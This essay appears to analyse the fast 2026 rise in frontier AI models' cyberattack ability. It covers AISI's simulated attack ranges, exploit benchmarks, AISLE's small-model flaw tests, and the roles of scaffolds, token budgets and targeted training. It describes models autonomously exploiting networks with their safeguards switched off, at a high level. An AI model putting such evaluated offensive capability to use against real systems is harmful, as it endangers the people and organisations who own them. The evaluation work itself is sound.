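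Halving the failure rate is a large improvement, though much less dramatic than a first success. The security company XBOW found a similar gain when it tested how well the same two models detect flaws. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

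The averages also suggest that some steps were much harder than others. Mythos Preview's three completed attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 managed. If failures had been equally likely at every step, the unfinished attempts would have ended after about 13 steps on average. Perhaps most attempts failed at a difficult stage near the middle, which Mythos Preview got past more often. In that case, the model improved mainly by getting past one or two hard steps, and its reliability on the others may have changed little. A record of where each attempt ended would help to distinguish these explanations.

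AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. If the improvement was real, some of the progress happened between versions of a single model, and a graph with one point per release would show it as part of a jump.

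### Two companies within weeks

Anthropic expected its rivals to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's cyber ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. When AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 a week later, Willison (2026), who blogs about AI, described the model as comparable to Mythos Preview but available to everyone. In AISI's May figures, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

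Sixteen days is far too short to develop a frontier model in response to a competitor, so OpenAI must already have been working on GPT-5.5. Whatever produced its cyber ability was therefore available to both companies before either had published a result. This counts against any explanation that relies on a secret method or data set at Anthropic, and it makes a fluke less likely. On the general index, Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, but in AISI's cyber tests both companies' models were well above the earlier trend.

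The timing is weaker evidence about what the two companies had in common. Their models scored almost the same on the ECI, so a single general ability could explain the result, but similar training or separate decisions to work on security could explain it equally well. A better test would be to find a developer whose models have similar general scores but do poorly on cyber tasks. If that developer had done little cyber training, this would be strong evidence that general ability is not enough to do well on cyber tasks.

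### Later models and a harder range

By July 2026, The Last Ones was close to saturation. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the full simulation. AISI had been building harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

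GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

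All-or-nothing scoring explains less of this change than of the earlier one. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate was 10% and GPT-6 Astra's was 90%, the failure rate per step in any attack of ten or more equally difficult steps must have fallen about twentyfold. Even if GPT-6 Astra's true rate was 76%, which is just about compatible with eleven straight successes, the failure rate per step would have fallen about eightfold. It seems more likely that GPT-6 Astra could get past something that stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time. This fits AISI's account of the attempts, in which both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

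A network configuration error may have contributed. It let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If the Astra models found this shortcut and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, a single discovery could account for much of the difference.

Tests with many separate challenges show a smaller gap between the same generations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation carried out with OpenAI, used 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). No single obstacle can decide the result across that many challenges, as one can on a single range.

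The pass-or-fail score on Zero Energy didn't distinguish the two Astra models, but their time and cost differed. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, was 15.4 hours and $168.

The models achieved these results under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off their safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and the network had automatic protection but no security staff. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

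As of late October, AISI's blog listed no update to its May estimates. AISI said cyber progress in 2026 outpaced its forecasts even though it kept raising them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. In The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls the pace since April "striking" and sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

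Forecasts that are repeatedly too low suggest that progress has been faster than AISI assumed, but they don't show how much faster. The two ranges don't provide a rate either. Mythos Preview was announced five months before GPT-6 Astra was released, but the ranges have different defences and only one contains a planted route, so nobody can convert the step from one to the other into a number of doublings. A new estimate would require a larger set of long tasks that have reliable human timings and that the best models still sometimes fail.

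### The lag of open-weight models

Another way to measure pace is to see how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the two groups on 70 narrow tasks and on the ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

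On these figures, open-weight models sped up along with the frontier but did not come closer to it in ability, despite the shorter lag. When the frontier's horizon doubles every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best model's horizon is 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as that of the best open-weight model. When it doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that it is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

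On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. If it was the latter, a model could match the frontier in specific cyber skills and still fail at whole attacks.

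Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which affects how much their lag matters. A full attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. That would help with tasks V4-Pro sometimes completes, but not with tasks where it always gets stuck in the same place.

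These comparisons involve closed models released no later than February 2026, and AISI says they don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, still trailed the leading American closed models. Beren predicted that open-weight models could reach Mythos Preview's cyber level within about a year, by April 2027. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models may match the Astra models' higher level on Zero Energy sometime in 2027.

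## What caused the rise in cyber ability

At least four things could have helped models get better at cyberattacks so quickly: stronger general coding and reasoning, training aimed at cyber tasks, better scaffolds and larger token budgets. To isolate the effect of one, testers have to vary it while holding the others fixed. Public evidence rarely comes from such tests, because a new release usually changes several of these things at once.

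The answer may also differ between parts of the work. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, splits cyber work into five stages: searching a large body of code for places worth examining, detecting flaws there, verifying that they are real and serious, and then either repairing them or exploiting them, which means turning them into working attacks. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, the security startup whose claims about small models came up earlier.

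### Which stage jumped

Anthropic's comparisons of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview show that exploitation changed the most. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw in real software. On OSS-Fuzz, a collection of about a thousand open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. They graded the worst crash it caused on five levels, from a basic crash to full control of the program. In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which university researchers built with outside partners, the tester supplies a known flaw and the model only has to build an attack from it.

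| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CyberGym** | Reproduce a known flaw (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| **OSS-Fuzz, two lowest levels** | Find a way to crash a program | About 250 to 275 crashes | 595 crashes |
| **OSS-Fuzz, highest level** | Take full control of a program | 0 | 10 |
| **ExploitGym** | Exploit a supplied flaw (898 tasks) | 15 | 157 |
| **ExploitBench** | Exploit a supplied flaw in a browser component (41 tasks) | 0 | 21 |
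| **Firefox 147** | Exploit flaws in a browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |

The CyberGym scores show no discontinuity. hugobowne's *Section 3*, a digest of the Mythos Preview system card, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 51%. Each of the next two models appeared two to three months after the one before and scored 16 points higher. The number of crashes at the two lowest levels of OSS-Fuzz slightly more than doubled, while successful exploits on ExploitGym rose more than tenfold.

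All-or-nothing scoring could also explain this contrast. If an exploit took ten independent steps and the success rate at each rose from 67% to 83%, as the CyberGym score did, the share of completed exploits would rise from 1.8% to 15.5%. The actual shares on ExploitGym were 1.7% and 17.5%, but the match is weak evidence because the number of steps was chosen to fit these results.

ExploitBench helps test this explanation because it gives models credit for partly completed attacks. A program scores each attempt on 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage, inside the browser component's protective barrier. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get past that barrier, which it did in over half of the 41 cases. Most of the difference between Mythos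 Preview and the other models therefore arose at a single obstacle, whereas if small gains had compounded, models should have dropped out gradually along the way. But each tier may itself consist of many small steps, so gradual improvement could still explain the difference.

The 181 successes in the Firefox test are mostly repeated solutions to a couple of problems. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws, according to harshitrathod (2026), who summarises the system card on a personal blog. The attempts by Opus 4.6 also came from earlier, less controlled tests. With the two flaws removed, Mythos Preview still did better than all earlier models and used four other flaws.

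A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better once those two flaws were removed. Transcripts suggest that it had recognised them as the most promising but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored more widely without them. This is unusually direct evidence that finding flaws and exploiting them are different abilities. Mythos Preview shows the same split on harder targets. It found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but failed to produce a working exploit.

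There is less evidence on verification and repair. Human reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating for 89% of 198 reported flaws, but Carlini and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for Opus 4.6, so this can't show a jump. For flaws that corrupt a program's memory, a checking tool also does much of the verification by detecting the error when it occurs. With such a tool, Opus 4.6 had already sent Firefox's developers 112 reports with no false alarms. Anthropic says Mythos Preview is also substantially better at repairing flaws, though the company's headline comparisons concern finding and exploiting them.

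### AISLE's test of small models

Fort tested how much of Mythos Preview's published work cheaper models could reproduce. He took a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Mythos Preview had found and exploited, and gave eight small or cheap models just the function containing it. He told them the function's purpose and that one of its inputs came from the network, then asked for a security assessment. Each model answered once, without tools. All eight detected the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

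In a follow-up, Fort described the system's defences and asked whether an attacker could exploit the flaw. The models assessed the defences correctly and proposed plausible approaches. He then gave them a practical constraint that Mythos Preview had overcome. None found Mythos Preview's solution, though several suggested others, which AISLE did not test.

Results varied much more on a second flaw, from the OpenBSD operating system. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as robust. The ranking changed again on a third task, a short program that looked vulnerable but was safe. GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, but the smaller GPT-OSS model got it right, and few of the more than 25 models that AISLE tested did so. AISLE first ran that test in May 2025,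 and Opus 4.6 now passes it. Fort concludes that cyber ability is jagged, with no model best at every task.

In the most important published reply, Chase Brower gave the smallest model the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with more models, running most of them three times on the original function and three times on the repaired one.

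| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120b** | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Codestral 2508** | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| **GPT-OSS-20b** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Kimi K2** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

In 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code, the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. A model that calls almost any code vulnerable will get a perfect score on a test made up only of vulnerable code, so the original eight out of eight is weak evidence of skill. The evidence is stronger for GPT-OSS-120b, which got both versions right every time, but it had only three runs on the repaired code. A model that wrongly flagged that code 60% of the time would still get all three right about one time in sixteen.

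False alarms matter far more in a real search, where nearly all the code is safe. If a project has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw, a model that wrongly flags 68% of safe functions will raise about 6,800 false alarms. The rate is probably lower on ordinary code, which looks less like flawed code than a freshly repaired function does. Even at 1%, a reviewer would face about 100 false alarms for every real flaw.

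Isolating the function also removes other difficulties. A model that starts with a whole codebase has to choose which of thousands of files to examine, and it may be able to spot a flaw only by comparing code in several places. To build an exploit, it then has to run the program, see why an attempt failed and revise the exploit, often many times. Fort acknowledges most of this. He calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, notes that he gave them no tools, and says he is not claiming that Mythos Preview lacks ability.

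Fort also argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search much as he did by hand, then filter out false alarms. A company could then run cheap models over everything instead of paying for one expensive model that has to choose where to look. This is plausible for flaws that a checking tool can confirm, provided the cheap model can also produce an input that triggers the flaw, which Fort's test didn't require.

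AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a system that competes with what Anthropic offers, while Anthropic profits if customers believe that the model matters most. AISLE's record gives its argument some weight. The company credits its system with finding more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 announced in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It found them with models older than Mythos Preview, and says that Anthropic's models did not consistently beat the alternatives.

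AISLE's result still shows that non-frontier models can detect some serious flaws in a small piece of code. This fits the steady rise in CyberGym scores but does not explain the jump in exploitation.

### General improvement and cyber training

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this ability, and that it was a by-product of general improvement. The model's coding did improve a great deal. According to Bennett (2026) in *Claude Mythos Preview*, it scored 93.9% on the software-repair test SWE-bench, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, so its failure rate was about two-thirds lower.

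Outsiders can't inspect the data or practice tasks behind Mythos Preview, so they have to take the statement on trust. The word "explicitly" also allows for incidental training in security. A model trained on a large share of the public internet learns from security manuals, descriptions of past attacks and records of repaired flaws. Carlini and colleagues themselves credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". RL on programming could also include finding and repairing security flaws, without anyone considering it cyber training. The by-product claim could therefore be true in the sense that no team set out to teach the model hacking, even if the model had a great deal of relevant practice.

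AISI interpreted the next strong model in a similar way. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees such abilities as a by-product of wider gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch reports a more cautious statement from AISI, that further increases could follow quickly if the ability is emerging in this way. The conditional version is easier to defend, because tests of a finished model reveal little about how it learned its abilities.

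GPT-5.5 is also not a clear example of cyber ability arising as a by-product. Eleven weeks before its release, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described that earlier model as the first the company had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in the same way, either OpenAI and Anthropic reached nearly the same level of cyber ability with different amounts of targeted training, or Anthropic's model had more relevant practice than the company's statement suggests.

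GPT-5.3-Codex solved 77.6% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, solved 67.4%. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, barely changed, rising from 56.4% to 56.8%. Without other evidence, these two results would suggest that targeted cyber training alone raised cyber skill.

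But other scores improved at least as much. Failures fell by 31% on the capture-the-flag challenges, 37% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench, and 43% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests ordinary office tasks on a desktop computer. Breaking into a system requires many command-line operations, so a general gain in operating computers could account for the whole cyber improvement. To separate that gain from the effect of the vulnerability training, OpenAI would have needed to publish results for an otherwise identical model without the training.

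OpenAI's models also improved at cyber tasks before the company began training them directly on vulnerabilities. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, it said the model had stronger cyber capabilities than any it had released before. Progress therefore doesn't require such training, though the training may speed it up.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is the best available test of how much general improvement alone raises cyber ability. Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model not specifically trained for cyber tasks, and says any cyber skill it has likely reflects general gains. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model finds vulnerabilities about as well as the larger Mythos models but exploits far fewer of them. On the Firefox test, it had almost as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its full success rate was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos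 5.

If Anthropic's description of Opus 5 is accurate, general improvement is enough to make a model excellent at detecting vulnerabilities and fairly good at exploiting them. Mythos 5 is still better at exploitation, for at least two possible reasons. It may be better because it is larger, which is also the most likely reason for Mythos Preview's lead on general benchmarks, or because it had more practice at the later stages of an attack. Results from two Mythos-sized models with different training would distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic hasn't published any.

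Specialised models could provide the opposite test, by showing how much targeted training achieves without high general ability. AISLE's eight models can't show this because they are general or coding models. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI released a week after the Mythos announcement, can't either, because it starts from a very capable model. Expert Insights' *OpenAI Fires Back at Anthropic With A New Agent* (2026) describes it as a version of OpenAI's flagship model fine-tuned for defensive security, with support for examining compiled programs without their source code. GPT-5.4-Cyber also refuses fewer security requests, so it could outscore the ordinary version simply by attempting tasks that the ordinary version declines.

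A small model trained heavily on security would be more informative. If it succeeded at every stage of an attack, that would show that targeted training is enough. If it became good at recognising flaws but still failed at long attacks, it would probably lack planning and persistence, which models also need for other tasks.

### The scaffold

Testers can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's by running one model with several scaffolds, or several models with one. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic did the second, using the same simple scaffold for Mythos Preview as in their earlier searches, so a better scaffold can't explain the improvement. They also report that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning, so expert guidance was not always necessary. This is an anecdote, and they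 don't say how often such attempts failed.

ExploitBench allows a rough comparison of the effects of better models and better scaffolds. When all models used the same scaffold, with at most 300 turns per attempt, Mythos Preview achieved complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws and the other models achieved none. A proprietary scaffold raised one of those other models from zero to two, so on this test the better model made a much larger difference than the better scaffold.

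That comparison isn't fully independent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built the benchmark, but Anthropic ran the Claude models and submitted the transcripts, which the researchers verified. Testing a single proprietary scaffold also can't show what the best possible one would achieve. AISLE's record suggests that a well-designed system greatly improves older models' results at the searching and verifying stages, which ExploitBench skips.

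On ExploitGym, each model ran with the scaffold its developer recommends. This is fairer to models tuned to work with particular tools, but part of any difference between companies' models could come from the scaffold. The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview mostly avoids this problem because both ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A scaffold can also determine whether extra tokens help. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it eventually loses track of what it has already tried. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the testers added a tool that compresses earlier work so the model can continue. Without something like it, most of a 50-million-token budget would be wasted. AISI says it cannot precisely separate how much the scaffold and the model each contribute, but that comparisons using the same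 type of scaffold suggest the ability to use a large budget depends on the model.

### The token budget

Models do better on cyber tasks when they can use more tokens. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so equal gains required increasingly large increases in tokens. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no sign of a plateau, when it tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks.

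This relationship may be unusually strong in cyber work. According to The Decoder, AISI found that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. A model that can detect its failures can keep searching for a better answer, but without feedback it has no basis for choosing its fiftieth answer over its first. Part of the rise in cyber ability may therefore reflect how easy it is to check whether an attack works.

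Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had equal limits in the main comparisons: 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated corporate network, 300 turns on ExploitBench and two hours on ExploitGym. A larger budget therefore does not explain why Mythos Preview did better. It also does not explain the rise in AISI's time horizons, which AISI measures at a fixed 2.5 million tokens per task.

For the same number of tokens, however, Mythos Preview costs five times as much as Opus 4.6, so the same money would buy five attempts at each task with Opus 4.6 for every one with Mythos Preview. With one attempt at each ExploitGym task, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 and Mythos Preview on 157. Five attempts could raise Opus 4.6's total to 75 at most, and would probably raise it less because it would often succeed at the same tasks again. Price could therefore account for no more than about two-fifths of the gap on this test.

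The time limit also affects how models compare. Zvi notes that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 on the exploit benchmarks with two hours per task but fell behind with six. Publishing only the two-hour results would make the models look more alike than they are.

The budget also makes other improvements look larger. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, quotes an AISI analysis from July which found that the cyber trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applied to the February estimate, this would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so the contribution of the model and that of the budget are not simply additive. These invented success rates show the difficulty:

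| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Older model** | 5% | 10% |
| **Newer model** | 20% | 50% |

The total gain is 45 points. If the tester enlarges the budget first and then changes the model, the budget accounts for 5 points and the model for 40. In the other order, the model accounts for 15 points and the budget for 30. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the rise came from the budget. However, neither change alone would have produced most of the gain.

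AISI warns that its findings may not extend beyond cyber tasks, and that METR's results suggest larger budgets do not keep improving performance on all software work. In real operations, attackers would have to pay for their own runs, but AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so spending limits would stop few serious attackers on tasks of this size.

### An experiment to separate the causes

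A developer could settle much of the dispute about cyber training by running RL twice from the same pretrained model. Both runs would use the same amount of RL, but one would include cyber tasks and the other would replace them with ordinary programming tasks of similar length and difficulty. Testers would then give both models the same scaffolds and token budgets, and score searching, detecting, verifying, repairing and exploiting separately.

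If the version without cyber practice did nearly as well at every stage, Anthropic's by-product explanation would be right. If it matched the other version at detection but produced few exploits, Beren's suspicion that targeted training produced the jump would look much more plausible. Repeating the test at several budgets would show whether cyber training teaches a model something it otherwise can't do, or only lets it succeed with fewer attempts. The developer should also train more than one copy of each version, since in experiments on small networks, chance alone sometimes determined whether a model learned a skill.

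Even this design would leave the security material in the pretraining text. To measure its effect, the developer would have to remove it and pretrain again, which costs far more and might also make the model worse at programming. Researchers could do this with small open models, though these may not be capable enough to attempt a full exploit.

Anthropic came close to such an experiment with Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model in April 2026, Anthropic said it had tried during training to reduce the model's cyber capabilities more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, but according to Zvi its cyber ability was similar. The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%.

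Opus 4.7 improved at coding but not at cyberattack. This doesn't necessarily show that the two abilities are separable, because Anthropic tried to hold cyber ability down. It would hardly have done so unless it expected that ability to rise with the rest, as the by-product explanation predicts. Training a model to perform badly at something it could otherwise do is also different from never teaching it. Testing a version of Opus 4.7 without the intervention, using the same scaffold and budget, would show how much cyber ability the coding gains had brought with them.

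## Whether other abilities rose at the same time

If one general ability caused the rise in cyber skill, abilities that have little to do with hacking should have risen at about the same time. Some improvement is expected in every field, so how fast each field improved is more informative, especially if the fast ones share something that the slow ones lack.

### Fast and slow fields

| Field and test | Earlier result | Later result | How testers check success |
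|---|---|---|---|
| **Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4)** | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | A program compares the final answer with the correct one |
| **Unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3)** | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | The game records what the player achieves |
| **Rebuilding whole programs (MirrorCode)** | None | 56%, July 2026 | Tests on the rebuilt program |
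| **Long computer tasks completed in full (OSWorld 2.0)** | 20.6%, June 2026 | 31% to 42%, later in 2026 | Mostly programs that inspect the final state of the computer |
| **Expert exam questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools)** | 57.8%, June 2026 | 60.9%, September 2026 | An answer key |
| **Open-ended AI research** | None | Two papers, both rejected, mid-2026 | Expert judgement |
| **Persuasion** | None on the same test | Better than expert humans, June 2026 | People's views and donations |
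| **Laboratory biology by novices with AI help** | Mixed results with mid-2025 models | None | Results at the bench |

Scores rose fastest in mathematics and games. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives both Tier 4 scores in the table, the later one for GPT-6 Astra. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the whole collection. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, the early score of 5% would have been about 9% of the solvable ones, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

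ARC-AGI-3 places a model in small games it has not seen before and gives it no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% around the test's launch in March 2026. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that the leading model had reached 30.2% by 24 July. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% six weeks later.

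Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how models in MirrorCode worked alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best score of 56% shows that models can do very long software projects, but MirrorCode has results from only one date, so it can't show how fast models gained this ability.

Progress on computer tasks looked slow when OSWorld 2.0 came out. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the benchmark's 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim in one task, the agent must find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives halfway through and changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

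Later models have done much better. Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists 31.4% for Claude Opus 5, 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The last figure comes from Anthropic's own run, which used modified tasks and grading. Opus 5 scored 39.6% on the modified version, according to Anthropic's results as reported by Vellum, about eight points above Steel.dev's figure. Differences in set-up could therefore account for about eight of the 21 points between the first score and the latest. Even so, the score rose from 20.6% to 31.4% in the roughly two months between the releases of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which is slow only compared with progress in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3.

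Progress in biology can't be compared yet. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported mixed results from a randomised trial of novices in a laboratory, but the participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't measure progress since then. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

### One company's gains over twelve weeks

Differences between companies, dates and set-ups affect most of these comparisons. Comparing two successive models from one developer avoids much of this problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* reproduces Anthropic's scores for both. The last column below gives the fall in the failure rate, because a three-point gain means more when a model is already close to 100%.

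| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific work at a command line)** | 24.7% | 52.6% | 37% |
| **Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work)** | 42.0% | 55.8% | 24% |
| **CursorBench (programming)** | 70.5% | 73.4% | 10% |
| **OSWorld 2.0, full completion** | 36.1% | 41.7% | 9% |
| **Humanity's Last Exam, no tools** | 57.8% | 60.9% | 7% |
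| **Humanity's Last Exam, with tools** | 63.8% | 65.0% | 3% |

Other abilities generally rose too, as we would expect if they depended on a general ability, but their rates of improvement differed by a factor of ten. Gains also varied within a single subject. In science, the model improved enormously on long computer tasks but very little on exam questions. Anthropic also reports that accuracy on factual questions answered from memory was slightly lower than for the previous model of this class, although the difference was within the margin of error.

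A single ability could still produce some of this pattern. In the equation behind the ECI, a gain of ten points in ability raises a score from 50% to 73% on a test with a slope of 0.1, but only to 55% on one with a slope of 0.02. Humanity's Last Exam may be a test with a shallow slope. If so, scores on it should also have risen slowly in earlier generations and at other companies. If they once rose quickly and now barely move while scores on command-line work improve quickly, a change in what developers train for is the better explanation.

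### Jagged capabilities

It is easier to find evidence that AI systems are better at some skills than others than evidence that their skills improve at different rates. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors during long tasks. In one study they cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. That gap probably has little to do with reasoning ability and arises because there is far more training text about the United States.

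Performance depends on a task's length as well as its subject. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on an earlier version of OSWorld, whose median task takes a person about two minutes, and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0. Tasks that people found easy were often hard for the agents. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the overall task, since the agents could usually carry out the individual steps. They forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes.

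The scores support this account. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and Opus 4.8 satisfied 54.8% of them on average. If it had passed each one independently at that rate, it would have completed fewer than one task in a million. It completed one in five, so success and failure must cluster by task. It could complete some workflows from beginning to end, while in others something went wrong that affected many checkpoints at once.

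Jaggedness alone doesn't count against a general ability. People with high general intelligence are better at some things than at others, and an ability that improves every skill can still leave them at very different levels. But jaggedness does make success at one task a poor guide to success at another, and lists of weaknesses go out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts thought AI could not solve mathematical problems that required novel insight. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that by August an unreleased version of Claude had improved on a result about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where certain special points of a function lie. Mathematicians had previously proved that the hypothesis holds for about 42% of those points, and the model's proof raised this to more than 66%. Bengio and colleagues'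 list of things AI could not do also included useful housework by robots, and the proof is not evidence that robots can now do it.

### Why checkable tasks might rise fastest

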